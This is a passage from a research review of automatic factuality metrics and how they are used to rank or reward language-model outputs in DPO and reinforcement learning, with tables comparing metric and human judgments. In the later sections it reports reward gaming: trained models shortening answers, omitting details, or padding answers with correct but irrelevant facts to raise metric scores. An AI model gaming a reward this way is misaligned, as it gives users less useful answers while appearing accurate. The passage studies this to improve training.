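The second correlation is negative because more name errors mean less factual text. With three votes and two possible labels, the majority can differ from the author only if both crowd workers disagreed with the author, which must have happened often enough to lower the correlation from 0.81 to 0.47. Lee and colleagues trust the author's labels more because the author knew the task and spent a long time on each sample. The author also helped develop the metrics, so the higher figure may partly reflect shared assumptions about what counts as factual.

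The continuations also varied in score. Correlations usually drop when the texts are more alike, and one model's answers to the same prompt tend to be alike.

*Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models* (Muhlgay, Ram and colleagues, 2023) tested agreement at the level of systems. Its benchmark, FACTOR, gives a model a passage and four possible next sentences, only one of which is true. The model's score is the share of passages for which it assigns the true sentence the highest average probability.

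This score sometimes ranks models differently from perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text. For example, OPT-66B had a worse perplexity than the much smaller GPT-J-6B but a better FACTOR score on Wikipedia. Human annotators labelled 1,200 completions from the two models and found OPT-66B's more factual. This supports using FACTOR to choose between models, but FACTOR cannot serve as a reward for a response because it never scores text that a model writes.

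### The validation of VeriScore and SAFE

Song and colleagues compared VeriScore with human judgment mainly at the level of claims, testing four language models as verifiers on the 320 claims that their annotators had labelled. They chose GPT-4o, which had an F1 of 0.84 for supported claims and 0.73 for unsupported ones. All four models did worse on unsupported claims than on supported ones, with F1 between 0.64 and 0.76. This weakness matters for training, because the model being trained is supposed to stop making unsupported claims.

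The annotators and the models read the same search results, so the comparison tests whether a model reads evidence as a person does, not whether the evidence is complete or correct. To see how much the search had missed, Song and colleagues looked for more evidence on 15 claims that the annotators could neither confirm nor refute. Reading the full web pages confirmed only one. Two were too vague to check, and a further search weakly contradicted one of the remaining twelve. Better evidence would have settled few of these claims, although 15 is a small sample.

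A metric that splits text into claims can make mistakes when extracting the claims as well as when verifying them. In most agreement studies, the person and the model label the same list of claims, so extraction mistakes do not count. These mistakes are not rare. In the October 2026 reproduction by Amatya and colleagues, two of the authors separately labelled 300 extracted claims, and both judged that 24 of them were not claims at all.

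Song and colleagues tested extraction by having raters compare VeriScore's claims with SAFE's. The raters often preferred VeriScore's, but their instructions were to choose the list with the least unverifiable content, which is what VeriScore's extraction aims for. The comparison also left out SAFE's relevance check to save time and money, so the full version of SAFE might have done somewhat better. In a separate test on five texts, the check removed 11% of 211 claims. Of those removed, 42% were tautologies or not claims, but the other 58% were relevant, so the check would have removed some of SAFE's good claims too.

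SAFE's developers applied it to prompts on 38 topics but, according to Song and colleagues, compared it with human labels only on the FActScore biographies. Those labels record whether Wikipedia supports a fact, while SAFE searches Google. Min and colleagues rechecked 30 facts about little-known people that annotators had marked as unsupported, and found 3 of them supported elsewhere on the web. One was the title of a memoir by Hibo Wardere, which Google Books lists but Wikipedia does not mention. If a metric's search found the memoir, its label would differ from the annotator's, though each would be correct for the source used.

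Searching the web also introduces errors. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) introduces a rival metric, BAFE, and reports that it agrees with human annotators more often than SAFE does. In one example, SAFE ran up to five searches for a single claim, got repetitive and misleading extracts, and wrongly accepted that the film *City of God* had 50 Academy Award nominations. BAFE searched once, used the top five results and judged the claim correctly. Because BAFE's developers chose the examples, these show how SAFE can fail but not how often it does.

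### Agreement in recent studies

Agreement was modest in two 2026 studies of difficult material. In one, *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, annotators labelled 958 claims about specialist concepts. VeriScore's labels matched theirs on 69% of the claims (kappa 0.27), compared with about 58% expected by chance. The annotators relied mainly on VeriScore's own search results, which the paper warns may have raised the agreement.

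*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) is about systems that search for sources and write long, cited answers. Fifteen researchers assessed 80 claims for faithfulness to the cited sources, accepting a claim only if the sources supported every part of it. An LLM judge agreed with the researchers on 69% of the claims and on 75% of the judgments about whether a citation supported its claim.

In 85% of the disagreements, or about 21 of the 80 claims, the judge accepted a claim that the researchers did not fully accept. ChatGPT had the same tendency as a verifier in FActScore. A lenient judge consistently rewards claims with partial support, whereas errors split equally between the two directions would mostly add noise to the reward. Some of the disagreement came from one system whose claims were hard to interpret. Without that system, agreement rose to 75% on claims and 81% on citations.

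A better verifier would not remove every disagreement of this kind. *DeepFact* (2026) describes a verifier that splits sentences into claims and searches the wider literature, but reports that it can still miss important evidence, find the right source but overlook a nuance, or fail to check a minor claim inside a long sentence.

Agreement with humans can look higher when a judge rates larger units instead of single claims. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025) used an LLM to judge whether the lists of statements produced by a metric were correct. A list counted as incorrect if even one statement had a minor flaw. The LLM's verdicts matched human labels 81.3% of the time on a small sample. This figure is not directly comparable with the 69% for single claims, because a judge that misses nine of the ten errors in a list can still agree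 with the annotator that the list is incorrect.

The results of *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) come closest to what DPO needs, because the judges chose between two long factual answers. GPT-4o agreed with the paper's reference labels on 63% of the pairs with one prompt, and on 78% with a different prompt and a different way of reading its answer. Guessing would give 50%. If the reference labels are right, using the choices from the second setup for DPO would still train a model in the wrong direction on 22% of the pairs.

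Search can also correct a model's grading of its own answers. In *SAGE* (2025), GPT-3.5 graded its own short answers to questions from the AmbigQA dataset. It accepted 81% of them without search and 64% with search, which is close to their score of 63% against reference answers. GPT-3.5 is an old model, but the result shows why high average scores from a judge without access to evidence need checking, especially when the judge is also the model being trained.

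### How often people agree with each other

Annotators do not always agree with each other, which limits how closely a metric can agree with them. The next table compares annotator agreement in five studies. Three use Fleiss's kappa, which extends the idea of Cohen's kappa to more than two raters. FRANK and VeriScore report other measures of raw agreement, which can be converted into the chance that two annotators agree.

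| What people checked | Source of the labels | Two annotators agree | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers to questions | SAGE | 97–98% | 0.95–0.98 |
| Facts in biographies, using Wikipedia | FActScore | 88–96% | not given |
| Claims from varied texts, using search results | VeriScore | 87% | 0.73 |
| Summary sentences, using the article | FRANK | 82% | 0.58 |
| Claims about specialist concepts, using search results | 2026 study of scientific data | 72% | 0.30 |

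VeriScore's kappa of 0.27 means that it agreed with the annotators almost as well as they agreed with each other in the same study (last row). The annotators' labels are too inconsistent to show whether VeriScore is accurate. The high agreement on short answers is weak evidence of agreement on long ones, where annotators must also decide what a claim means and how much evidence is enough.

Min and colleagues sorted the disagreements between their annotators by cause. In 21% of cases, one annotator had made a mistake. About 70% were debatable. For example, Wikipedia's page on Gerhard Fischer is titled "Gerhard Fischer (inventor)", but the metal detector associated with him had been invented decades earlier by someone else, so annotators may disagree about whether he was an inventor. They may also disagree about whether Chadwick Boseman, an actor who produced one music video, was a producer.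 Inconsistent pages and confusion between people with similar names explained the rest.

Song and colleagues found similar problems with VeriScore's claims. Three annotators gave different labels to the claim that Jessica Barboza was born in São Paulo, probably because several people have that name. Another claim, that a karate title had "solidified" Chuck Norris's reputation, combines a fact about a contest with a judgment about its effect.

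Careful instructions and worker selection improve agreement. In FRANK, workers had to score more than 85% on a qualification test and were regularly shown sentences with planted errors. The majority vote of three workers agreed closely with an expert on a sample of 201 items, with a kappa of 0.86. Pagnoni and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the votes of three crowd workers reached only 0.65, and the votes of more than nine reached at most 0.74.

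*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) screened its raters more strictly. The researchers gave 100 crowd workers 20 comparisons that the researchers had already rated, and kept only the 24 workers who agreed with them at least 85% of the time. This removes careless raters, but also careful ones who apply a different standard. High agreement after such a screen shows that people can apply the researchers' definition of support, but not that most readers share it.

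Style affects people's judgments too. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* cites a finding by Hosking and colleagues (2024) that an assertive response can skew how many factual errors annotators perceive. The paper suggests that people may not always pay enough attention to errors, and that time limits and fatigue may make this worse. Averaging more raters reduces random mistakes, but does not help if confident wording misleads most of them in the same way. Annotators who look up each claim are partly protected because they can check it against the evidence.

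### Do LLM judges beat crowd workers?

If people are this unreliable, a metric that disagrees with them could be right. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* reports that judges able to check facts with outside tools agreed with the reference labels on long factual answers more often than human annotators did. The paper notes that earlier work also reported a method that sometimes outperformed non-expert annotators.

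The result is plausible for facts that someone can look up. A program applies the same check to every date in a long biography, while a crowd worker may tire or skip a search that would take several minutes. But the reference labels came from the researchers who had built the judges. A developer who decides which side is right may share the assumptions built into the metric, for example that a fact missing from Wikipedia should count as wrong. The metric would then agree with the developer more than with other people, whose disagreement would look like carelessness. The results of Lee and colleagues fit this pattern, and their data cannot establish whether the crowd workers were careless or the author and the metrics made the same errors.

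Developers of factuality metrics often supply the human labels themselves. *LongRecall* (2025), a metric for how many reference facts a text includes, used only its developers' labels. Min and colleagues also did their own labelling when they tried FActScore on ten summaries of research papers. The metric's average score was 73.6, while theirs was 66.2. Developers often understand the task better than anyone they could hire, and the second case shows that they do not always favor their own metric. Still, outside annotators would provide a more independent check.

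Hiding the metric's verdicts from whoever settles the disagreements is an easy precaution. In *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, the annotators did not know which metric had produced each output. Blinding prevents deliberate or unconscious favoritism but does not remove shared assumptions, so having independent experts write down the evidence for each decision is the stronger test.

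Even that test has a limit, because if FActScore's annotators are typical, outright mistakes cause only about a fifth of human disagreements. A judge that doesn't get tired can clearly do better than people in those cases. In debatable cases, such as whether one music video makes someone a producer, an LLM judge that always gives the same answer is more consistent than a group of people, but not more correct. Training on its answers teaches the model one standard of evidence, which the developer has to choose and other readers may not accept.

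## Can a metric rank training examples in place of human annotators?

A metric that scores many claims incorrectly can still be useful for training if it usually ranks the more accurate of two responses higher. Offline training with DPO relies on this ability because the metric ranks several sampled responses to each prompt and the model learns from the resulting pairs. Human annotators take part only if the developers ask them to check the result.

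### How the pairs come out

Suppose a model answers the prompt "Write a short biography of Ada Lovelace" four times. With invented counts, the scores might look like this:

| Response | Claims | Supported | Precision | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| B | 10 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| C | 16 | 12 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| D | 20 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Four responses make six pairs. If the developer ranks the responses by precision, the shorter one is preferred in every pair. The preferred responses average 8.5 claims and the rejected ones 17, so a model could learn from these pairs to write less.

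Real responses are likely to show the same tendency. A short biography can include only the facts the model is most likely to get right, while a longer one has to add details that fewer sources mention. Short responses are also more likely to get a perfect score by chance, which gives them an advantage if the developer keeps only the highest-scoring response. If every claim has an 80% chance of being right, a five-claim response gets a perfect score 33% of the time, and a twenty-claim response about 1%.

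Ranking by F1@20 mostly reverses the preference, with the longer response ranking higher in five of the six pairs. D ranks above A even though D contains eight unsupported claims. Another option is to pair only responses of similar length, as Chen, Asai and colleagues did.

### FactTune

Tian and colleagues ranked responses by their average score per claim, with no reward for length. Their method, FactTune, used prompts about well-known people and common medical conditions, all with Wikipedia pages. For training, Llama-1 with 7 billion parameters wrote 2,960 biographies. For each of 150 medical conditions, it also answered six questions, such as "What are the common symptoms of a stroke?", six times each. The medical answers form up to 13,500 pairs, about as many as the biographies form.

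The researchers built two sets of pairs from these responses. For one set they used FActScore with a small Llama model as the verifier. For the other they used the confidence score, which measures how consistently Llama-1 answers a question about each claim. They first fine-tuned Llama-1 and Llama-2 on all the responses, good and bad, and then ran DPO on one set of pairs.

In a revised version of the paper from 2024, Tian and colleagues tested the models on 125 new people and 100 new conditions. The table shows the average number of correct and incorrect facts per response, according to FActScore:

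| Model and training | Biographies: correct | Biographies: incorrect | Medical: correct | Medical: incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1, fine-tuning only | 13.5 | 6.5 | 10.0 | 6.9 |
| Llama-1, FActScore pairs | 14.5 | 3.7 | 12.6 | 4.2 |
| Llama-1, confidence pairs | 9.7 | 2.4 | 11.5 | 5.6 |
| Llama-2, fine-tuning only | 13.5 | 6.5 | 10.7 | 6.2 |
| Llama-2, FActScore pairs | 19.3 | 2.8 | 13.3 | 3.0 |
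| Llama-2, confidence pairs | 11.7 | 3.5 | 12.9 | 5.3 |

Training on pairs ranked by FActScore reduced errors and increased correct facts in all four comparisons, so the models did not become more accurate just by writing less. Training on pairs ranked by confidence, however, shortened the biographies. Llama-1 made fewer errors but also stated almost four fewer correct facts per biography.

The size of the improvement depends heavily on the baseline. Tian and colleagues reported 12.2 errors per biography for Llama-1 with fine-tuning only in the 2023 version of their paper, but 6.5 in the version a year later. The model trained on FActScore pairs made about 3.7 errors in both versions, so the reported reduction in errors shrank from 69% to 43%.

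Training on either biographies or medical questions slightly improved accuracy on the other. Tian and colleagues also applied FactTune to Llama-2-Chat, which had already been trained with RLHF. Its accuracy on medical questions rose from 61.9% to 63.5% after training on biographies, and to 66.7% after training on medical answers. GPT-4 judged the model trained on FActScore pairs more fluent than the fine-tuned baseline in only 33 of 100 comparisons, but judged the model trained on confidence pairs more fluent in 75 of 100.

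### What people found when they checked FactTune

FActScore produced all of these accuracy figures and also ranked one set of training pairs. To find out whether the model had only learned to score well on the metric, Tian and colleagues hired raters through Prolific for the 2023 version. Each rater received a response and the title of a Wikipedia article, then counted the facts in the response and how many were incorrect. The responses came from Llama-1 before and after training on the pairs ranked by FActScore.

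| Responses | Judge | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Human raters | 0.582 | 0.846 | 0.264 |
| Biographies | FActScore | 0.669 | 0.921 | 0.252 |
| Medical answers | Human raters | 0.662 | 0.838 | 0.176 |
| Medical answers | FActScore | 0.534 | 0.806 | 0.272 |

Human raters found that the share of incorrect facts fell by more than half on both subjects. This is good evidence that training on a metric's rankings can make a model more accurate. If the model had only learned to exploit the verifier's mistakes, FActScore would have risen without an improvement in the human ratings.

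The medical results also show that a metric's bias can change during training. FActScore's scores were 12.8 points lower than the human raters' before training, but only 3.2 points lower afterwards. A developer who corrected for the initial bias would have estimated an accuracy of 93% after training, while the raters found 84%.

Agreement between the raters and FActScore is limited evidence of accuracy because both relied on Wikipedia. If Wikipedia is wrong or out of date, a model that repeats it looks accurate to both. The raters were also not chosen for medical knowledge, so they could compare an answer about strokes with an article but might not notice that the answer left out an urgent warning sign. Each rater decided what counted as a fact, so the percentages depend partly on how finely the raters divided the text.

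Tian and colleagues do not report how many responses the raters checked or how often they agreed. The FActScores in the human check also differ from those in the paper's main results, where Llama-1's biographies improved from 0.568 to 0.812, so the raters may have seen an unrepresentative sample. The check covered neither Llama-2 nor the confidence pairs. Most importantly for replacing annotators, no model in the study was trained on pairs that people had ranked for accuracy, so FactTune shows that metric rankings can work but not that they work as well as human rankings.

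### Separating factuality from helpfulness

Every FactTune prompt asked for facts, but chatbots are also asked for stories, which it makes little sense to fact-check. In FLAME, Lin and colleagues had the model sort prompts by whether an answer required factual knowledge from Wikipedia. For example, a brief history of coffee required it, unlike a story about a pig who goes to the moon. Of the 3,200 prompts in their fine-tuning data, 1,013 were fact-seeking.

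To create preference pairs, Llama 2 70B wrote four responses to each prompt in a larger set and graded them for helpfulness from 1 to 5. The highest- and lowest-graded responses became a helpfulness pair. For fact-seeking prompts, the responses with the highest and lowest scores on a separate factuality measure also became a pair. Lin and colleagues discarded a factuality pair if its helpfulness grades differed by more than 0.5, which kept large differences in helpfulness out of the accuracy signal. The final model learned from 18,603 helpfulness pairs and 4,211 factuality pairs.

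When the researchers made factuality pairs for every prompt instead of sorting the prompts first, GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to the standard model's 46.8% of the time, down from 51.7%. But the model's biographies became slightly more accurate.

Lin and colleagues chose the factuality score by testing several versions on responses in which people had marked the errors. For each version, they ranked the responses by the number of errors it found and calculated the Kendall correlation between that ranking and the human one.

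| Verifier | Unit checked | 5 retrieved passages | 10 retrieved passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 7 billion parameters | claim | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | claim | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Llama, 7 billion parameters | sentence | 0.20 | 0.25 |

They chose the smaller model with ten passages. If ties are ignored, a correlation of 0.34 means the score orders 67% of pairs the same way people do. Going from five passages to ten raised that share by only one percentage point, less than checking claims instead of whole sentences did.

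A score that gets a third of the pairs wrong can still help, because correct labels outnumber wrong ones two to one and random mistakes partly cancel out over thousands of pairs. The most and least accurate of four responses should also be easier to tell apart than an average pair. But training required comparing the share of correct claims in four responses to the same prompt, while the test compared error counts across responses to varied prompts, where a score could do fairly well just because long responses contain more errors.

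### Why more accurate examples can make a model less accurate

Before building FLAME, Lin and colleagues ran a pilot study with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The model's biographies had a FActScore of 39.1 when written unaided and 55.4 when the model could read retrieved passages. They used the biographies written with retrieval as preferred responses and the unaided ones as rejected responses. Almost every label should have been right, yet training on these pairs lowered the FActScore from 35.7 to 23.5. When they instead used FActScore to rank the model's unaided biographies, training raised the score from 37.9 to 41.6.

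Lin and colleagues suggest that the retrieved passages contained facts the model did not know, so training taught it to state unfamiliar facts, which it made up when it had no passages. Human-written answers may have a similar effect. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 44.7 on FActScore for biographies after fine-tuning on human answers and 48.5 after fine-tuning on its own answers. Training on an annotator's correct preference can therefore make a model less factual if the preferred text contains facts the model doesn't know.

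FLAME's final version fine-tunes the model on its own answers to fact-seeking prompts and on human answers to all other prompts. The next table shows the results of adding this change and the factuality pairs to standard training one at a time. The scores are FActScores on biographies and on two collections of other factual prompts.

| Training | Biographies | Alpaca Fact | FAVA |
|---|---|---|---|
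| Standard fine-tuning and helpfulness pairs | 42.3 | 41.6 | 52.9 |
| With the model's own answers to fact-seeking prompts | 46.3 | 43.9 | 55.0 |
| With factuality pairs as well | 47.9 | 48.7 | 58.9 |

On biographies, the metric-ranked pairs account for only 1.6 of the 5.6 points gained, but on the other two collections they account for about two thirds of the gain. GPT-4 preferred the final model's answers to the standard model's 51.2% of the time, so the extra accuracy did not reduce helpfulness as GPT-4 judges it. All evaluation of the trained models was automatic, and Amatya and colleagues found no released code to compare a reproduction against.

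### Labels for responses and sentences

*FactAlign* uses KTO, so it needs responses labelled good or bad instead of preference pairs. GPT-3.5 splits each response into claims and checks them against Wikipedia, and a response counts as good if its F1@100 is above 0.75. This cut-off happened to divide the responses roughly in half. Cut-offs of 0.65 and 0.85 gave worse results.

A response needs many supported claims to score well on F1@100. A response with 55 claims, all supported, scores 0.71 and counts as bad, while one with 160 claims, 60 of them unsupported, scores 0.77 and counts as good.

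A second set of labels, for individual sentences, offsets some of this leniency. A sentence with any unsupported claim counts as bad, even in a response that counts as good. The training treats each sentence as a continuation of the prompt and the sentences before it. When the developers removed the sentence labels in a test with one round of training, precision fell from 78.4% to 73.3%.

Three rounds of training, with new responses each time, had different effects on two models:

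| Model | Claims before | Claims after | Precision before | Precision after | F1@100 before | F1@100 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | 66.8 | 135.1 | 77.4% | 79.6% | 61.7 | 86.5 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 121.5 | 132.6 | 71.9% | 78.5% | 80.0 | 87.3 |

Training on the same labels led Gemma mainly to write more and Llama 3 mainly to make fewer errors. Gemma's F1@100 rose by almost 25 points, mainly because its responses became twice as detailed. Multiplying the number of claims by the unsupported share gives about 15 unsupported claims per response before training and 28 afterwards. Llama 3 already wrote long responses, so it had less to gain from adding claims. Its unsupported claims fell from about 34 to 29 per response.

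The developers also mixed in general preference data. Without it, the model often repeated itself, and its F1@100 after one round was 61.3 instead of 77.1. The developers did not ask people to check the trained models' accuracy. When Amatya and colleagues retested the released Llama 3 model, its F1@100 was only 2.7 points higher than the original model's.

### Keeping only the pairs on which two metrics agree

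If some of a metric's labels are wrong, a developer can try to discard the doubtful ones. Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026) did this in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* to make one-sentence summaries of news articles and Reddit posts more faithful to their sources.

For each source, a model wrote two similar summaries, so that they would differ in a few details but not in style. Two metrics that need little compute then scored both summaries. One was the version of SummaC that uses all the entailment values, and the other was SBERTScore, which finds the document sentence closest in meaning to each summary sentence. The researchers kept a pair for DPO only if both metrics preferred the same summary. This removed 27% to 37% of the pairs, depending on the model and dataset.

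Suppose that each metric ranks the more faithful summary higher 80% of the time and that their mistakes are independent. Both are right on 64% of pairs and both are wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%. If we keep only those pairs, 94% of them have the correct label.

The two metrics probably make some of the same mistakes. Both compare a summary with individual document sentences, so both should score a summary higher if it copies one of those sentences. Agreement between the metrics can't remove this bias toward copying.

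Ye and colleagues evaluated the results with AlignScore, a metric that had no role in choosing the pairs:

| Model | News: before | News: after | Reddit: before | Reddit: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 61.9 | 86.6 | 84.9 | 94.2 |
| GPT-J | 59.7 | 75.8 | 89.6 | 93.8 |
| Llama 3.2 | 86.1 | 88.7 | 91.4 | 93.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled version | 82.5 | 83.2 | 89.1 | 90.9 |

The older models, BART and GPT-J, improved most on news, where they also had the most room to improve. Some of this improvement would have happened without the filter. Ye and colleagues tried two ways of generating pairs with each model and dataset, which gives 16 comparisons of training with and without the filter. The filter raised AlignScore in 11 of them, and the largest increase was 8.1 points, for BART on news. It lowered AlignScore in the other 5, including all four comparisons for BART and GPT-J on Reddit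 posts.

The study had no human evaluation, so it is unknown whether people would find the summaries more faithful. ChatGPT compared the overall quality of summaries for 500 sources from each dataset, and it preferred the metric-trained summaries to those from the starting models 39% to 51% of the time. The main reason it gave for rejecting them was that they contained less detail, and leaving out details reduces the risk of an unfaithful statement.

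### Direct comparisons of human and automatic labels

Ye and colleagues also tested models trained on human preferences between Reddit summaries. This training lowered AlignScore from the starting model's level by 11.8 points for BART, 8.1 for GPT-J and 1.2 for Llama 3.2, whereas training on metric-ranked pairs raised it for all three. But the annotators had chosen the better summary overall, not the more faithful one. The study also used a different training method for the human preferences and measured the outcome with another metric. The result gives reason not to expect training on general preferences to improve accuracy, but it doesn't show that labelling faithfulness with metrics is better than having people do it.

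A fairer comparison would need people to label factual errors specifically. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) collected such labels for long answers to questions. Annotators marked facts that were wrong or that the supplied passages could not verify, and separately marked irrelevant and missing information. This labelling took about six minutes per question, the same as ranking four answers by overall preference, and annotators agreed with each other more often. Both kinds of feedback came from people, so the study does not show how automatic labels would have performed.

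*MiniCheck* compared the accuracy of automatic and human labels on 80 examples from the synthetic data used to train the metric. Three of its developers checked the examples and agreed on a correct label for each. The automatic labels were right for 80% of one type of example and 78% of the other, while individual annotators averaged 85% and 88%. The annotators had an advantage because their votes helped settle the correct labels. With only 40 examples of each type, the five-point gap on the first type could easily be chance.

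The clearest result in favor of human labels comes from *USB* (2023), a collection of summarization tasks. It compares human labels with labels from simple heuristics for training models to classify statements as factual or not and to correct factual errors. Models trained on human labels did better on every task, and even 5% of the human labels could outperform the full heuristic set. With that 5%, models scored 90.4 on classification, close to the 95.1 from all the human labels, but only 11.2 on error correction, compared with 32.9. However, simple heuristics are weaker than the metrics in FactTune or FLAME, and none of these tasks involved ranking responses for DPO.

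Automatic labels let developers create as many preference pairs as they like, but more pairs do not always help. *Beyond Under-Alignment* (2024) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on increasing numbers of preference pairs. Results on two factual datasets soon stopped improving, and on a third they fell sharply. Lin and colleagues likewise gained almost nothing by increasing their factuality pairs from 3,315 to 5,126. If a few thousand pairs are enough, careful human labeling is a realistic alternative.

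None of these studies shows whether a metric can replace human annotators for ranking. To find out, researchers would have to have people and a metric rank the same responses, train one copy of a model on the human-ranked pairs and another on the metric-ranked pairs, and have other people check both models without knowing which was which. Tian and colleagues cite a price of about $4 per biography, so human labels for all 2,960 of FactTune's training biographies would cost roughly $12,000.

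## What happens when the metric is the reward in reinforcement learning?

FactTune and FLAME used a metric once, to rank responses a model had already written. In online reinforcement learning, the metric scores new responses throughout training, so the model has many more chances to find and repeat whatever the metric overrates.

### An entailment score for summaries

Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, trained a summarizer this way on BBC articles. They began with an 11-billion-parameter version of Google's T5 model, which they had already fine-tuned to write one-sentence summaries. An NLI model judged each new summary, with the whole article as the premise and the summary as the hypothesis. For an article $x$ and a summary $y$, the reward was

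$$(1-\alpha)\log P(\text{entailment} \mid x, y) + \alpha \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}$$

The second term is a KL penalty. The researchers tried a weaker penalty ($\alpha = 0.1$) and a stronger one ($\alpha = 0.2$).

Three people rated each summary of 100 test articles, with instructions to answer "no" if they saw even a slight flaw. The last column of the table gives the share of summaries that the NLI model accepted across the whole test set.

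| Training | People: supported by the article | People: salient | People: concise | NLI model accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 27.3% | 61.6% | 35.0% | 63.9% |
| Supervised, on examples the NLI model accepts | 31.3% | 61.3% | 34.3% | 74.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, stronger penalty | 39.0% | 70.6% | 45.3% | 83.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, weaker penalty | 56.6% | 78.0% | 61.0% | 94.7% |

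With the weaker penalty, the share of summaries that people judged faithful doubled, and the summaries' other ratings also improved. The same NLI model was much less useful for filtering training data. Removing the summaries it rejected, about 40% of the data, raised the human faithfulness rating by only four points.

The NLI model classified more summaries as faithful than the raters did, by 37 percentage points before training and 38 points afterwards. Because this gap barely changed, a developer who relied on the model would have badly overestimated how faithful the summaries were but estimated their improvement almost correctly.

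At 94.7%, however, the reward can't rise much further. A majority of raters still rejected 39 of the 100 summaries, and 28 of those contained a small addition such as a name, number or job title. For example, one called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador, although the article never mentioned his job. The NLI model had accepted most of these summaries, so more training on its score would not remove such errors.

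Training also shortened the summaries from an average of 21.7 words to 17.7 and raised the share of their words that appear in the article from 69% to 75%. Copied passages grew only slightly longer. To see what the model had learned, Roit and colleagues examined 60 cases in which the NLI verdict changed during training. In 27 of them, the new summary left out a detail such as a time or place, and in 13 it used a vaguer description. For example, in a summary about two astronauts, "landed in Florida" became "returned to Earth".

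People may welcome such omissions in a one-sentence summary because they make it more concise. But a version of T5 with 220 million parameters omitted far more, writing summaries half as long as the reference summaries. The larger models shortened theirs only a little under the same settings.

### Precision, detail and relevance

In a 2025 paper, revised in July 2026, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta applied reinforcement learning to long factual answers. They were concerned about reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. These models do well in mathematics and programming but often make more factual errors than non-reasoning models. On six sets of factual prompts, 55.0% of the claims by DeepSeek-V3 were supported according to VeriScore, compared with 44.7% of those by its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1.

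As with preference pairs ranked by precision, the easiest way for a model to get a high precision reward is to write less, because it is much more likely to get one fact right than all fifty. The researchers report that models trained only for factuality learned to write much shorter, less detailed answers.

Rewarding the model for each supported claim removes that shortcut but creates another. In an early experiment, the researchers asked a model "Who is Leon Wildes?" It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and instead gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law. The answer was detailed and precise but contained almost nothing about Wildes. In the extreme case, a model could recite the same accurate Wikipedia article in reply to every question.

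The reward therefore has three terms. For $S$ supported claims out of $T$ (the paper writes $F$ for $S$), it is

$$\frac{S}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+S) + \mu B$$

The first term is close to precision, with a 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when an answer has no claims. The second rewards detail with diminishing returns, so going from 9 supported claims to 19 adds as much as going from 19 to 39. In the third term, $B$ is 1 if an LLM judge prefers the answer to a reference answer, and 0 otherwise. The judge is the original model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which first writes its own answer to the question and then compares the two. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

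VeriScore was at first too slow to use as a training reward, because it worked largely one step at a time and took about two minutes per answer. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues rewrote it to extract claims from all sentences at once, run the searches without waiting for each to finish, and verify the claims in parallel. With eight copies of Llama 3.3 70B on 32 graphics processors, scoring an answer took less than five seconds. Training used about 4,000 prompts with four answers each. Scoring those 16,000 answers one after another would take 22 days at two minutes each, or 22 hours at five seconds each.

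The researchers first fine-tuned the model on the most precise of ten answers to each of 3,000 other prompts. This raised precision by 10.9 points but reduced the average number of supported claims from 23.5 to 17.5, the paper's clearest measured evidence that selecting for precision shortens answers. They then used a version of GRPO that subtracts the group's average score but does not divide by the standard deviation, so tiny differences between scores do not become large advantages.

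The next table compares versions of the reward. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail, λ = 0.01 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
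| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, λ = 0.01 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, λ = 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The model rewarded for precision and detail has the highest precision and the lowest win rate. When the researchers examined its answers, they found more general statements that were correct but less relevant to the question. A developer who looked only at VeriScore would have chosen this model from the six.

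Rewarding precision alone did not shorten answers in this comparison. Supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0, but the reward hurt the win rate. These figures therefore don't support the claim that a factuality reward leads to much shorter answers, which comes from the paper's description of its experiments.

The paper's main model uses the precision and relevance terms with λ set to 0, so the detail term did not affect the headline result. The share of unsupported claims, which the paper calls the hallucination rate, fell by 23.1 points, from 55.0% to 31.9%. The paper also reports 23% more supported claims, but the original model's figures for the six benchmarks average 24.1 supported claims, not 23.5, which would make the increase 20%.

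| Benchmark | Precision before | Precision after | Supported before | Supported after | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 60.0% | 79.4% | 36.8 | 37.2 | 65.2% |
| FAVA | 48.3% | 70.3% | 30.7 | 30.8 | 51.3% |
| AlpacaFact | 60.2% | 79.7% | 30.7 | 36.9 | 50.4% |
| Biography | 25.9% | 47.1% | 10.3 | 14.8 | 59.8% |
| Factory-Hard | 22.2% | 54.8% | 7.8 | 20.2 | 47.1% |
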